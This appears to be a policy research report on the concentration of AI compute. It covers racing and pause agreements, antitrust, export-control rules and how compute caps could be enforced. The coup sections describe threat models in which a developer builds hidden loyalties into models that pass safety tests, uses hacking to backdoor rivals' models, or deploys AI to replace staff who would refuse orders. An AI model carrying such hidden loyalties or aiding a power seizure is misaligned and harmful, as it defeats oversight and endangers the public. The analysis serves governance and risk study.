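American export controls loosely cap China's share of compute and are meant to widen the gap between the two countries. A wider gap could slow the race if China concluded that it couldn't win. But China is a capable rival, and under the conditions Stafford and colleagues describe, holding it back could make it take more risks. The US government loosened some controls in 2026. In June, however, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition on AI rules, according to PYMNTS's *Leading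 AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the G7 leaders that cooperation on chips and on access to frontier models should exclude China.

### Merging the projects in one country

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which reduces their number and usually the enmity between them. The five leading American developers used 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Chinese companies had about 1.8 million, including smuggled chips, which is roughly what OpenAI alone used. If the five American developers merged, they would have more than three times as much compute as all Chinese companies combined, and no domestic rival to hurry them.

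Gan's formula gives a rough idea of how a merger of American developers could change the race with China. With three American developers and one Chinese developer, each accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the danger by at least 10.6%. If the Americans merge, leaving one developer in each country, the threshold falls to 5.0%. On these assumptions, the merger eases the race with China as well as the race among American developers.

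The merger may also change the assumptions. China could see a single American project as a military programme, even if nobody intended it as one, and respond with its own. If both governments thought that an early arrival mattered twice as much as Gan assumes, and that the winner would take everything, the threshold would be 15.5%, higher than before the merger. Raising only one of these inputs by that much would give a threshold of 9.5% or 8%, both below the pre-merger level.

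A country can race without any domestic competitor, as the United States did to build the atomic bomb. It had one main project, driven by fear of a German bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Edward Teller worried that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and urged the government to allow more time for calculations and tests. His colleagues thought this was very unlikely but, according to Emery-Xu et al., remained worried until after the first test.

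A merger therefore seems most likely to reduce racing if the foreign rival is far behind in capability and can check that the project isn't military. A commercial merger might alarm China less than a government takeover. Any single project would also pose a danger to political freedom. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a case for the less drastic step of running a cautious public project alongside the private ones, which could encourage private developers to be more careful.

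### Pausing is easier with few parties

Ten parties have 45 pairs of rivals that could distrust each other, while three have only three pairs. There is also a standard result about secret agreements on prices that applies to pauses. Suppose n equal firms share a prize in every period if they all cooperate. A firm that cheats takes the whole prize once, and cooperation then collapses for good. Nobody cheats as long as

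value of next period's payoff relative to this one's ≥ 1 − 1/n

To keep an agreement, two firms each need to value the next period at least half as much as the present one. With five firms, each needs to value it at least 80% as much, and with twenty, at least 95%. A period is the time it takes to discover cheating, so slow detection makes an agreement harder to keep.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that two firms may restrain themselves without a formal agreement. In their model, AI becomes dangerous when the best system gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed speed. Both firms race if the danger is low. If it is high, a firm in the lead eventually pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, and firms that are level can advance together at the pace of safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible,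 depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A delay between building a system and revealing it makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

A developer that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. In Gan's model, if one of three developers cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a firm's credible commitment to safety will slow its competitors. An early commitment is worth making if rivals respond to it, but otherwise it puts the developer at a disadvantage.

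Another problem is that a pause among the five leading American developers would leave out Chinese developers. Those five used only 38% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a bargain for such cases, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The bargain needs no outside enforcer if both sides prefer it to a race, but when the rewards of winning are high, this works only if the gap between leader and laggard is moderate.

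Gan finds that complete openness would slow a race as well as a common rule would. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would slow down. In practice, developers publish late and keep some of their work private. Immediate publication would also spread dangerous abilities faster, so it would reduce racing but increase misuse.

### Antitrust limits on safety agreements

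The conditions that help a few developers agree to a pause also help them fix prices, which is why agreements between rivals are suspect under competition law. On 21 September 2026, nine days after the labs endorsed slower development, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a lawsuit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow down AI, which the plaintiffs argue could harm paying subscribers. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, had already reported that American antitrust specialists feared a collective slowdown would be an illegal agreement.

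A good motive is a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The court held that judges should ask how an agreement affects competition and leave Congress to decide whether competition is harmful in a particular industry.

Safety standards have a better chance under antitrust law. Gan notes that the Justice Department weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying joint research ventures and standard-setting instead of banning them outright. An agreement to limit research compute differs from an agreement on prices because, at a given level of capability, it would leave more compute for customers, although they would wait longer for better models. A court might still see the wait as a restriction on what the companies sell.

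The companies have asked for an exemption from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and want safety talks to proceed under a structure they have designed. Critics quoted by Fudenberg and Koh similarly warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Bueno de Mesquita replies that companies can want common rules out of self-interest without aiming to exclude newcomers, because the rules relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

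A legal limit on the speed of development would avoid much of the problem, because companies that obey a law aren't making a private agreement. American companies are also allowed to lobby together for such a law, even if it would reduce competition. Without one, an independent inspector could check each developer's research spending and tell the others only whether it had complied. Rivals would quickly learn if someone cheated, but they wouldn't see the prices, customers or product plans that would help them collude.

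## Does concentration make it easier to seize power?

A group can seize power more easily if it has enough compute to do without other people's help and its opponents have too little to stop it. Concentration makes both more likely. But individual companies' shares of compute understate what a government could do, because a government can give orders to many companies at once. For example, American companies owned at least 78% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while OpenAI used about 11% of the compute then running.

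### Why coups have needed many people

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as head of the German government. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, workers across the country went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days. Kapp had soldiers, but he also needed people to run the ministries, railways and power stations.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this safeguard. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

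1. Anyone seizing power needs many people to fight, govern and keep services running, and some of those people may refuse.
2. AI systems will eventually be able to do this work instead.
3. Whoever controls how the systems are trained and instructed can make them obey.
4. A small group, or even one person, could then seize power without winning many supporters.

They think this could happen even in established democracies. Steps 2 and 3 are the most doubtful, because armies and ministries would have to hand over much of their work to AI, and the plotters would have to trust systems that developers still struggle to control.

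### Three routes and the compute each needs

Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to a coup, and compute matters at a different point in each.

A head of state or a general could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to one leader. Running these systems would not necessarily take a large share of the world's compute. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates the compute behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence. In the last quarter of 2027 in that scenario, about 1 million H100e run 600,000 copies of a very capable model, each at nearly 40 times human thinking speed, or about 1.7 H100e per copy. At that rate, a million AI officials and officers would need 1.7 million H100e, which is 11% of the compute running at the end of 2025 but under 2% of the 100 million H100e that Dean projects for the end of 2027.

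Alternatively, the head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into its models. The models would pass safety tests, be deployed in the army or the government, and later help the person they secretly serve. The victims could own and use all the chips involved, so neither owner shares nor user shares would reveal the danger. The danger depends on how many important systems come from the same developer. If a government divided its systems equally among four independent developers, one developer's hidden loyalty would reach a quarter of them. Concentrated training compute makes such a division harder because it leaves fewer developers to choose from.

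Finally, a few people could gain exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion or cyberattack. The leader's margin over rivals matters most here, because the plotters need to be stronger than whoever would resist them. More compute helps them train a better model and run more copies of it.

The routes can be combined. People with exclusive access to a model that is very good at hacking could use it to plant hidden loyalties in other developers' models.

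### When a seizure becomes permanent

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call power concentration "extreme" when AI helps one actor or a small group gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can effectively contest or reverse it. A short-lived coup in a small country would be a power seizure but would not meet this definition. The definition also covers cases without a coup, such as a company that dictates terms to governments because they can't function without its AI.

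They list unequal access to hardware as one of the causes. They write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of global AI compute, but this looks too high. According to Epoch AI's figures, the three owned about 55% at the end of 2025.

Stead and Hobbs also explain how such power could last. Rulers have always depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could remove them, and company heads depend on boards and executives. Loyal AI systems would make these people less necessary. The public would also lose bargaining power if the economy and the army no longer needed its labour.

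A regime that depended on AI would still need data centres, electricity and eventually new chips. Foreign suppliers could refuse to sell it chips, but its existing chips could keep working for years.

### From compute to more compute

A developer can use compute to run AI workers for paying customers and spend the revenue on more compute. It can also use AI workers to improve its own models, so that it gets more work from the same chips. If either loop works better for the leader than for its rivals, a small lead could become a large one.

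Anthropic's recent growth is an example of the revenue loop. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its compute spending rose from about $3 billion in that quarter to a reported $6 billion in the second and almost $10 billion in the third. Investors and lenders also helped pay for this increase, so revenue explains only part of it.

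Even a strong revenue loop needn't increase the leader's share of compute, because rivals have the same loop. The ratio between two developers' compute changes only if their compute grows at different rates.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.1 times as much compute as Google DeepMind. If both tripled their compute every year, the ratio would stay at 1.1, although the gap would grow from 160,000 H100e to 480,000 in a year. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled each year and DeepMind's tripled, the ratio would reach 2.6 after three years. To grow faster than its rivals, a leader has to earn more from each chip, raise more money from investors or pay less for its next chips. Google has an advantage on price. Dean estimates that it spent about $22,000 on servers for each H100e it added in 2024, compared with $39,000 for Microsoft.

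The research loop could be faster because it doesn't have to wait for new chips. Suppose a developer has a fixed number of chips, and the number of AI researchers each chip can run grows in proportion to

(all research done so far)ʳ

If r is 1, each doubling takes as long as the last. If r is 1.5, each takes 21% less time than the one before, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer, and progress slows down. Whatever r is, a rival starting from the same point with half as many chips takes twice as long to reach any given level. Its delay therefore keeps growing unless it learns of the leader's discoveries.

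This calculation leaves out experiments, which also need compute. Dean's best guess is that in late 2027 the leading developer will use 6% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, running more AI researchers won't help a developer much without more chips, and a large share of compute becomes more valuable.

Some evidence suggests that the research loop has started. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. That rate can't last long, since a year of it would multiply usage by about 4,000. This figure also measures how much AI labour the researchers use, which may have grown much faster than their output.

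The evidence on whether rivals are falling behind is mixed. China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI, so they have much less to spend on compute. Yet the best Chinese open-weight models are still only months behind the best public closed ones, so knowledge has kept spreading despite the revenue gap. A developer could slow this spread by keeping its best models and methods to itself.

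### Compute shares in the AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027 assigns compute shares to a fictional leading developer, which Dean assumes for illustration is OpenAI. Its share rises from about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 to about 20% at the end of 2027. So far the forecast has been quite accurate about compute but not about the lead:

| | AI 2027 | Estimate of what happened |
|---|---|---|
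| World's AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 16 million running |
| Leading developer's share, around the end of 2025 | 9% | 9% of compute sold, 11% of compute running |
| Lead over the next American developer, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The estimate of the lead comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which the AI Futures Project compared the predictions in its scenario with events. The group concluded that AI was advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures overall, although compute growth was mostly on schedule. OpenAI's share of compute had therefore risen about as fast as expected, but OpenAI did not have the expected lead.

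Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 suggests that rivals would still matter. The leader has 20% of the world's compute, Google's frontier work has 16%, and xAI and Chinese frontier developers have 12% each, so any two of these rivals together have more than the leader. The forecast assumes that China moves towards a single national AI effort, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

The scenario's finances suggest that the revenue loop becomes strong when a developer earns more than it spends on compute. The leading developer spends slightly more on compute than it earns in 2025, but it earns $45 billion and spends $40 billion in 2026, then earns $140 billion and spends $100 billion in 2027. Anthropic's revenue was also well above its compute bill in the third quarter of 2026.

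A later arrival of superintelligence wouldn't necessarily mean less concentrated compute. The AI Futures Project's newer scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Dean projects that the leading developer's share of compute will grow about 1.4-fold a year through 2027. If OpenAI's share grew at that rate from 11% at the end of 2025, it would reach almost 60% by the end of 2030. The limits on chip production and financing make five years of such growth unlikely, but two or three extra years could let the leader pull ahead or let its rivals catch up.

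### Which share matters?

For a power seizure, the share that one person or group can command has to be compared with what its opponents could put together. The answer depends on who is giving the orders:

| Who gives the orders | Share at the end of 2025 | Who might resist | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11% of running compute | The other four leading developers | 27% |
| All five leading developers together | 38% of running compute | All other users | 62% |
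| The US government, through American companies | At least 78% of compute sold | Owners elsewhere | At most 22% |

If OpenAI tried to seize power, not all four of its rivals would have to resist. Any two of them together had more compute than OpenAI, except the pair of Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. If each rival had an even chance of resisting, independently of the others, those that resisted would together have more compute than OpenAI about 63% of the time. In practice, the rivals might not notice the attempt until it was too late, or each might wait for another to take the risk.

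States could form coalitions too. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers" could build frontier models, although it puts the EU's share of the world's AI compute at only 5%. At the end of 2025, 5% was about 800,000 H100e, more than twice what is needed to finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. But the EU's chips are spread over many sites, and some belong to American companies that the US government could order to cut off access.

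The 78% in the table is an upper limit on what an American president could use, at least for chips whose owners we know. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that companies have rapidly expanded their share of AI supercomputer performance, so a government that wants a lot of compute has to get it through them. Courts, Congress or the companies could refuse to cooperate. Some data centres are abroad, where the host country could take them over. A government that seized the buildings would also need the models' weights and people who know how to run the systems.

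A dispute in early 2026 showed how such pressure might work. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove safeguards against using its models for mass surveillance of civilians and for fully autonomous weapons. According to the newsletter ExoBrain (2026), the company risked being designated a "supply chain risk" and being compelled under the Defense Production Act. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it "cannot in good conscience" remove the safeguards. Stead and Hobbs see the dispute as an early warning of how these risks will appear.

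Anthropic's refusal resembles that of the German civil servants in 1920, but it is less effective if the government can turn to another developer. If each developer has an 80% chance of refusing an improper order, independently of the others, the government has a 20% chance of finding a willing developer when there is only one to ask and a 67% chance when there are five. Having more developers therefore protects people better against a developer that tries to seize power than against a head of state who wants a developer's help to do so.

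### Can the owner of the chips stop the tenant?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. If the leaders of either company tried to seize power, the owners of the chips could cut off most of that company's compute, even if the contracts didn't allow it.

To stop a developer from using rented chips to seize power, the chips' owner would first have to notice the attempt. The power and traffic readings available to the owner would look much the same whether an AI system was planning a coup or helping a customer. The owner would then have to act before the developer had copied its models to other chips or used the models to take control of the site. A warning from one of the developer's employees might be more useful than anything the owner could measure.

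Having several owners strengthens the check only if each owner is likely to notice and act. Suppose a tenant rents a fifth of its compute from each of five owners and can carry on unless it loses more than half. If each owner independently has a 30% chance of noticing and cutting the tenant off, at least three do so 16% of the time, so a single owner of all the compute with the same 30% chance would be a better check. If the chance is 70%, five owners are better than one, because they stop the tenant 84% of the time.

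An owner might also join the plot, and its power to check the tenant makes it a valuable partner. The tenant could promise it money or political influence, but the owner would have reason to doubt the promise, because once the tenant controlled the army, it could take the data centres and refuse to deliver. The promise is more believable if the owner can still switch off the chips on which the new regime depends. Collusion is easiest when a few people run the owner and the tenant, when the owner holds a large stake in the tenant, or when the owner expects the plot to succeed with or without its help.

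Outside owners can't act as a check where a company owns the compute it uses, as Google and Meta mostly do. This check may weaken for other developers as well. Dean expects the leading developer to start building its own data centres in late 2026, and to own 6% of the world's compute by the end of 2027 while using 20%. Outside owners would then be unable to cut off about 30% of the compute it used. That 30% would be 6 million H100e, more than three times OpenAI's total at the end of 2025.

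Having one company own the compute and another rent it also does little to protect against a government that can give orders to both. All five hyperscalers are American, and so are OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Models that stay inside the company

Exclusive access already exists in a mild form. In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had models far more powerful than those they had released. Mills relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. In one public example of what such models can do, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

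Companies normally have a strong reason to release a better model, since customers will pay for it and a rival may sell one first. This limits how long a company has exclusive access to its best model. According to Mills, however, many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released, and staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. If companies did so, comparisons between public models would be a poor guide to who was ahead.

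Keeping a dangerous model private reduces the risk of misuse by outsiders but gives insiders a greater advantage. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility covers how it uses models itself. Some people favour a compromise in which companies keep the most capable models to themselves and let outsiders use them through products for business, science or mathematics. This would spread many of the benefits, but the company would still decide which abilities outsiders could use. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, which could include the people responsible for overseeing the company.

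The report is weaker evidence that anyone is close to being able to seize power. Two competing companies have such models, so neither has exclusive access to that level of ability. Many employees know about the models, and some talk to journalists. Mills's sources also describe the models as difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and a plotter couldn't rely on a model that its developer can't control. Better control methods would reduce the danger from AI systems acting on their own but also make them more useful for a coup.

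### Chips don't command armies

A large share of AI compute gives its holder no legal authority or troops. In 2026, a company with half the world's AI compute would still face police, soldiers and courts made up almost entirely of people. It could try persuasion, blackmail or cyberattacks, but it would depend on outside power stations and staff who could walk out.

This is a good reason to expect a coup by a head of state or a general before one by a company. Heads of state and generals already have authority over armed people, and AI would help them replace those who refuse orders. The danger from a company would grow as governments gave more military and administrative work to its models. Anyone tracking the risk should therefore watch how much of that work AI does and who supplies the AI, as well as shares of compute.

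Spreading compute more evenly between countries doesn't solve the problem either, because it may leave rulers better equipped against their own people. If a hundred governments each held 1% of compute, the HHI would be very low, but on Dean's figures for the end of 2027 each would have 1 million H100e, enough for about 600,000 AI workers. How safe citizens were from their ruler would depend on how compute was divided and supervised within their country.

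### One project or several?

Some proposals would merge Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the case for and against. Forethought also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the two aren't independent sources.

One project might be easier to supervise than five, which appeals to people worried about coups. Forethought suggests letting several companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, which would spread the benefits. It also suggests requiring the project to disclose its abilities and risks, and legally barring it from lobbying politicians, buying advertisements or investing in media companies. Strong government security might also stop people who want power from stealing the models,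 although a single project would attract more determined attacks.

However, a merger removes competitors, who are best placed to raise the alarm because they have the expertise to find hidden loyalties in each other's models and a commercial reason to expose them. Competitors also have to sell their best systems to keep up, while a single project could keep its strongest models to itself. A single project would probably also work more closely with the US government, which is led by one president. Forethought argues that rules written for a single project are easier to abandon than competitive pressure is to escape, and asks what would stop the project from ignoring those rules once it had enormous power.

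A rough formula helps to compare the two arrangements when the risks are small:

yearly risk ≈ number of projects × chance that each attempts a seizure × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose each of five projects has a 2% chance of attempting to seize power in a given year, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success. The total risk of a successful seizure is then about 0.5% a year. If the projects merge into one that also has a 2% chance of an attempt, the risk falls only if that attempt has less than a 25% chance of success. If good supervision halves the chance of an attempt, the threshold rises to 50%. The real probabilities are unknown, and the dispute over a single project is about how merging would change them. Supporters expect supervision to prevent attempts, while opponents expect an attempt to succeed far more often when no rival is left.

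Forethought is very unsure whether centralising AI development would be good or bad, but its tentative best guess is that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. That seems right for a project under one government, since the same person could command both the AI and the army. The case against centralising is weaker if the alternative is a few companies that all obey that government anyway.

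Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores an AGI project run jointly by several governments. No single head of state would have the right to command it, but the country hosting the data centres could still seize them. Dividing the sites among members would reduce this danger, as long as no member hosted enough compute to continue the project alone.

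## Can limits on compute shares be written into law and checked?

A government could cap a company's share of the world's AI compute, but it often couldn't tell from today's public evidence whether a company had broken the cap. OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 was between 8 and 14%, so an outside authority could not have told whether it was under a 10% cap. The clearest attempt to write percentages of compute into law, the American AI diffusion rule of January 2025, avoided this problem by limiting where each company could put its own chips. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

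### What the diffusion rule limited

BIS, the department's export-control agency, required a licence to export advanced AI chips to anywhere in the world and then created exceptions. A data-centre company that met strict security conditions could become a "universal validated end user". It could then build in most countries without further licences, though not in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Only companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could apply. BIS attached three limits to this status:

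| Limit | Which validated companies | What it capped |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Those headquartered in the United States | Compute outside the United States |
| 25% | Those headquartered in any of the 19 countries | Compute outside the 19 countries |
| 7% | Those headquartered in any of the 19 countries | Compute in any single country outside the 19 |

An American company with 1 million H100e would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in countries outside the 19, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it would have needed at least four of those countries to use the full allowance.

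The rule steered compute towards the United States and its partners, but it did not limit how much of the world total anyone held, because all three limits were percentages of a company's own compute. A company with 90% of the world's chips could have complied by keeping most of them in the United States, and one with 0.1% would have broken the rule by putting 8% of its chips in Brazil. Buying more chips for American data centres also increased the number a company could place abroad.

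This choice made the limits much easier to check, because a company can count its own chips and nobody has to estimate the world total. Each February and August, validated companies would have sent BIS a chip count for every facility, including chips that had arrived but weren't yet installed and chips lost, broken or resold.

The unit was total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. A chip without a fast 8-bit mode counts for more in TPP than in H100e. For example, a chip that performs 400 trillion operations per second on both 8-bit and 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 6,400 based on its 16-bit speed. That is 40% of an H100's TPP, but the chip counts as 0.2 H100e.

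A company's total included the chips that it, its subsidiaries and its parent companies owned. Rented chips therefore counted towards the owner's total, and if a different company operated them, both owner and operator needed authorisation. OpenAI would have had almost no chips to count. Under separate BIS rules for tenants, a validated company needed permission to train the most advanced closed models for a customer headquartered outside the 19 countries, but not to rent chips to that customer for inference.

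For buyers outside the 19 countries, BIS set absolute limits instead. Under ordinary licences, a country could receive up to 790 million TPP by the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100e, and twice that if its government gave security assurances. A company with the lesser status of "national validated end user" could have 40,000 H100e in a country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose these numbers to keep such companies about 12 months behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. A 90-day training run of 10²⁷ operations requires almost exactly 320,000 H100e. Absolute limits like these directly affect how many actors can train models at a given scale.

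### What replaced it

The limits remained in the federal code long after the department gave up on them. CustomsMobile's copy of the code, *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, still contained all three when checked in late August 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule aimed mainly at a different problem, rescinded them on 19 November.

Chinese AI companies had been using advanced chips remotely through data centres in other countries, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. American export law allowed this. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that providing computing capacity through the cloud was outside its export rules.

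Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s. In 90 days at 40% of their rated speed, they could perform 2.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, less than a four-hundredth of 10²⁷, so the rule covers customers far below the frontier. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems and decides licence applications case by case.

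The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. According to BIS (2026), the rule aims to treat remote access more like physical shipments. The rule does not limit how much compute an American company can own, and the exemption could raise American companies' share of compute in those five countries, because local competitors have to wait for licences.

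### What evidence could an authority use?

The United States nearly adopted a permanent requirement to report large clusters. A 2023 executive order told companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 50,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic or 100,000 in 16-bit. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed collecting this information every quarter. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the agency had finished its rule.

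The EU has a narrower duty in force. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model's training reaches 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law requires a regular count of chips, so an authority that wanted to check shares would have to combine several kinds of evidence:

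| Evidence | What it shows | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Training-run reports | Operations used for one model | The same run can use many chips briefly or fewer for longer; other research and inference are missing |
| Securities filings | Spending and commitments | Cost per H100e can differ fourfold between chips; many private companies don't file |
| Electricity surveys | Power used at each site | Compute per megawatt depends on the chips; the tenant may be unknown |
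| Sales and customs records | First buyer and destination | Resale, smuggling and the delay before chips are running |
| Satellite images and grid connections | Location, size and progress of a site | Which chips are inside, and who uses them |
| Owners' chip counts | Type and number at each site | False reports, and changes between reporting dates |

Data on data centres' electricity use should improve soon. The US Energy Information Administration proposed on 27 November an annual survey of data centres of 1 megawatt or more, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). About 1,400 would have to respond, and their answers would replace estimates such as the Harvard-led one in Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026). That estimate put the use of 403 American data centres at roughly 82 terawatt-hours a year, an average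 draw of 23 megawatts each.

Energy planners want figures on data centres' electricity use regardless of AI policy. *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) reports a government laboratory's estimate that data centres could use about 11.8% of American electricity by the end of the decade. But even an exact meter reading doesn't show how much AI compute a building holds. A reading of 100 megawatts could mean 69,000 H100e of Hopper chips, 121,000 H100e of Blackwell chips, or none if the building holds ordinary servers. To be much use for measuring shares of compute, a survey would also have to ask about chip types and tenants.

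Customs records identify a chip at export but don't show where it goes after it crosses the border. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* describes codes that officials created for the diffusion rule, which exporters would have entered in the export filing system for shipments to validated companies. Those codes couldn't have shown who was renting the chips a year later.

The most reliable check would be to compare sellers' sales records with owners' counts of their chips. Four of the five main chip designers are American. If an authority could see those four companies' sales by customer, and every large owner reported its chips by site, each sale should appear in both sets of records. Chips that appeared only in the sellers' records would point to smuggling, resale or concealment.

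Huawei probably wouldn't cooperate with such an authority, but that would add little error to the world total. Even if Huawei had twice the 710,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates, the total would rise by less than 4%. A cap on shares is therefore checkable in principle, if governments can demand records that are now private. They would need rental contracts as well as sales records, because sales records don't show who uses the chips.

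Even with perfect records, a company can't know its future share, because that depends on what everyone else buys. It could break a 10% cap without adding a chip if its competitors retired some of theirs. The practical solution is for the authority to estimate total compute, multiply it by the cap and publish the result as a number of H100e for the coming period, much as BIS published a quarterly schedule for national validated users. If the estimate were 16 million, a 10% cap would set the limit at 1.6 million. That limit would in effect be a 13% cap if the true total were 12 million, or an 8% cap if it were 20 million, but companies would know the limit in advance.

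### How companies could get round a cap

A company over an ownership cap could get under it by selling chips to an investment fund and leasing them back the same day. The law should therefore count a leased chip as the lessee's whenever the owner can't take it back within a set period, as in the attribution rule for rentals. Companies might respond with short leases that they always renew, so successive leases between the same parties should count as one. The law should also average each company's count over the reporting period. BIS would have measured the 50% limit only on its two reporting dates, so companies could have exceeded it in between.

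Two companies with 9% of compute each could belong to the same owner. The diffusion rule counted a company's "subsidiary and parent entities", which, read literally, leaves out sister companies. Another part of the rule included "other subsidiaries of the same parent", so this gap would be easy to close. But one person can also control two companies that have no common parent. A law would need to add up all the compute under the same control, using a test like Britain's material influence test.

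**Joint ventures.** Meta owns 20% of the venture behind its Hyperion campus but decides what runs there, so a cap should count all of the site's chips as Meta's. Counting only its ownership stake would miss four fifths of them. Where partners can only decide together, the venture should be treated as a separate actor when measuring shares. Under a cap, however, that would let companies multiply their allowances by forming more ventures, so it is safer to count the venture's chips in full against every partner, even though the shares then add up to more than 100%. The diffusion rule's disclosure requirement could help find such arrangements. It required validated companies to report stakes held by Chinese and other restricted investors, in some cases down to 1% or $1 million.

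A national cap that counted only domestic chips would push data centres abroad. The law should count chips anywhere in the world and assign them to the country where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. American export law can reach many of these chips because it also covers foreign-made ones that depend on American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept this worldwide reach when it rescinded the rest of the diffusion rule. The November rule also applies when a data centre changes its use after the export, and it adds together sites that are networked to work as one. It does not add together unconnected sites, so a customer could still rent 700 H100s at each of a hundred of them and run many copies of a model, though this would be a poor way to train one.

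**Reclassified chips.** The diffusion rule's limits counted only chips with a total processing performance (TPP) above 4,800, or above 1,600 if their performance density was also high enough. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of about 2,400 and falls below the density threshold, so a fleet of 1.5 million would not have counted, despite its value for inference. A cap should include every data-centre AI chip and set a second limit on total memory bandwidth. Companies can also relabel what their chips are for. The exemption for recommender systems would be a large loophole in a cap, because Meta could class half its fleet as advertising hardware and move it to frontier research later.

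### Comparing four remedies

The table uses figures for the end of 2025 to estimate roughly what each remedy would do. At that time, Google controlled about 2 million H100e of running compute, Meta 1.84 million, OpenAI 1.74 million, Anthropic 1.19 million and SpaceX 0.62 million. The table counts a company as capable if it has the 325,000 H100e needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁷ operations. It leaves out Microsoft and Amazon because their own use of compute is unknown.

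| Remedy | Capable actors | Leader's margin (H100e) | Largest company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 160,000 | 12.5% |
| Cap of 10% on each company | 5 to 7 | 0 | 10% |
| Separating clouds from developers | 5 | 100,000 | 11.5% |
| Clouds must rent 800,000 H100e to smaller developers | 5 to 7 | 160,000 | 12.5% |
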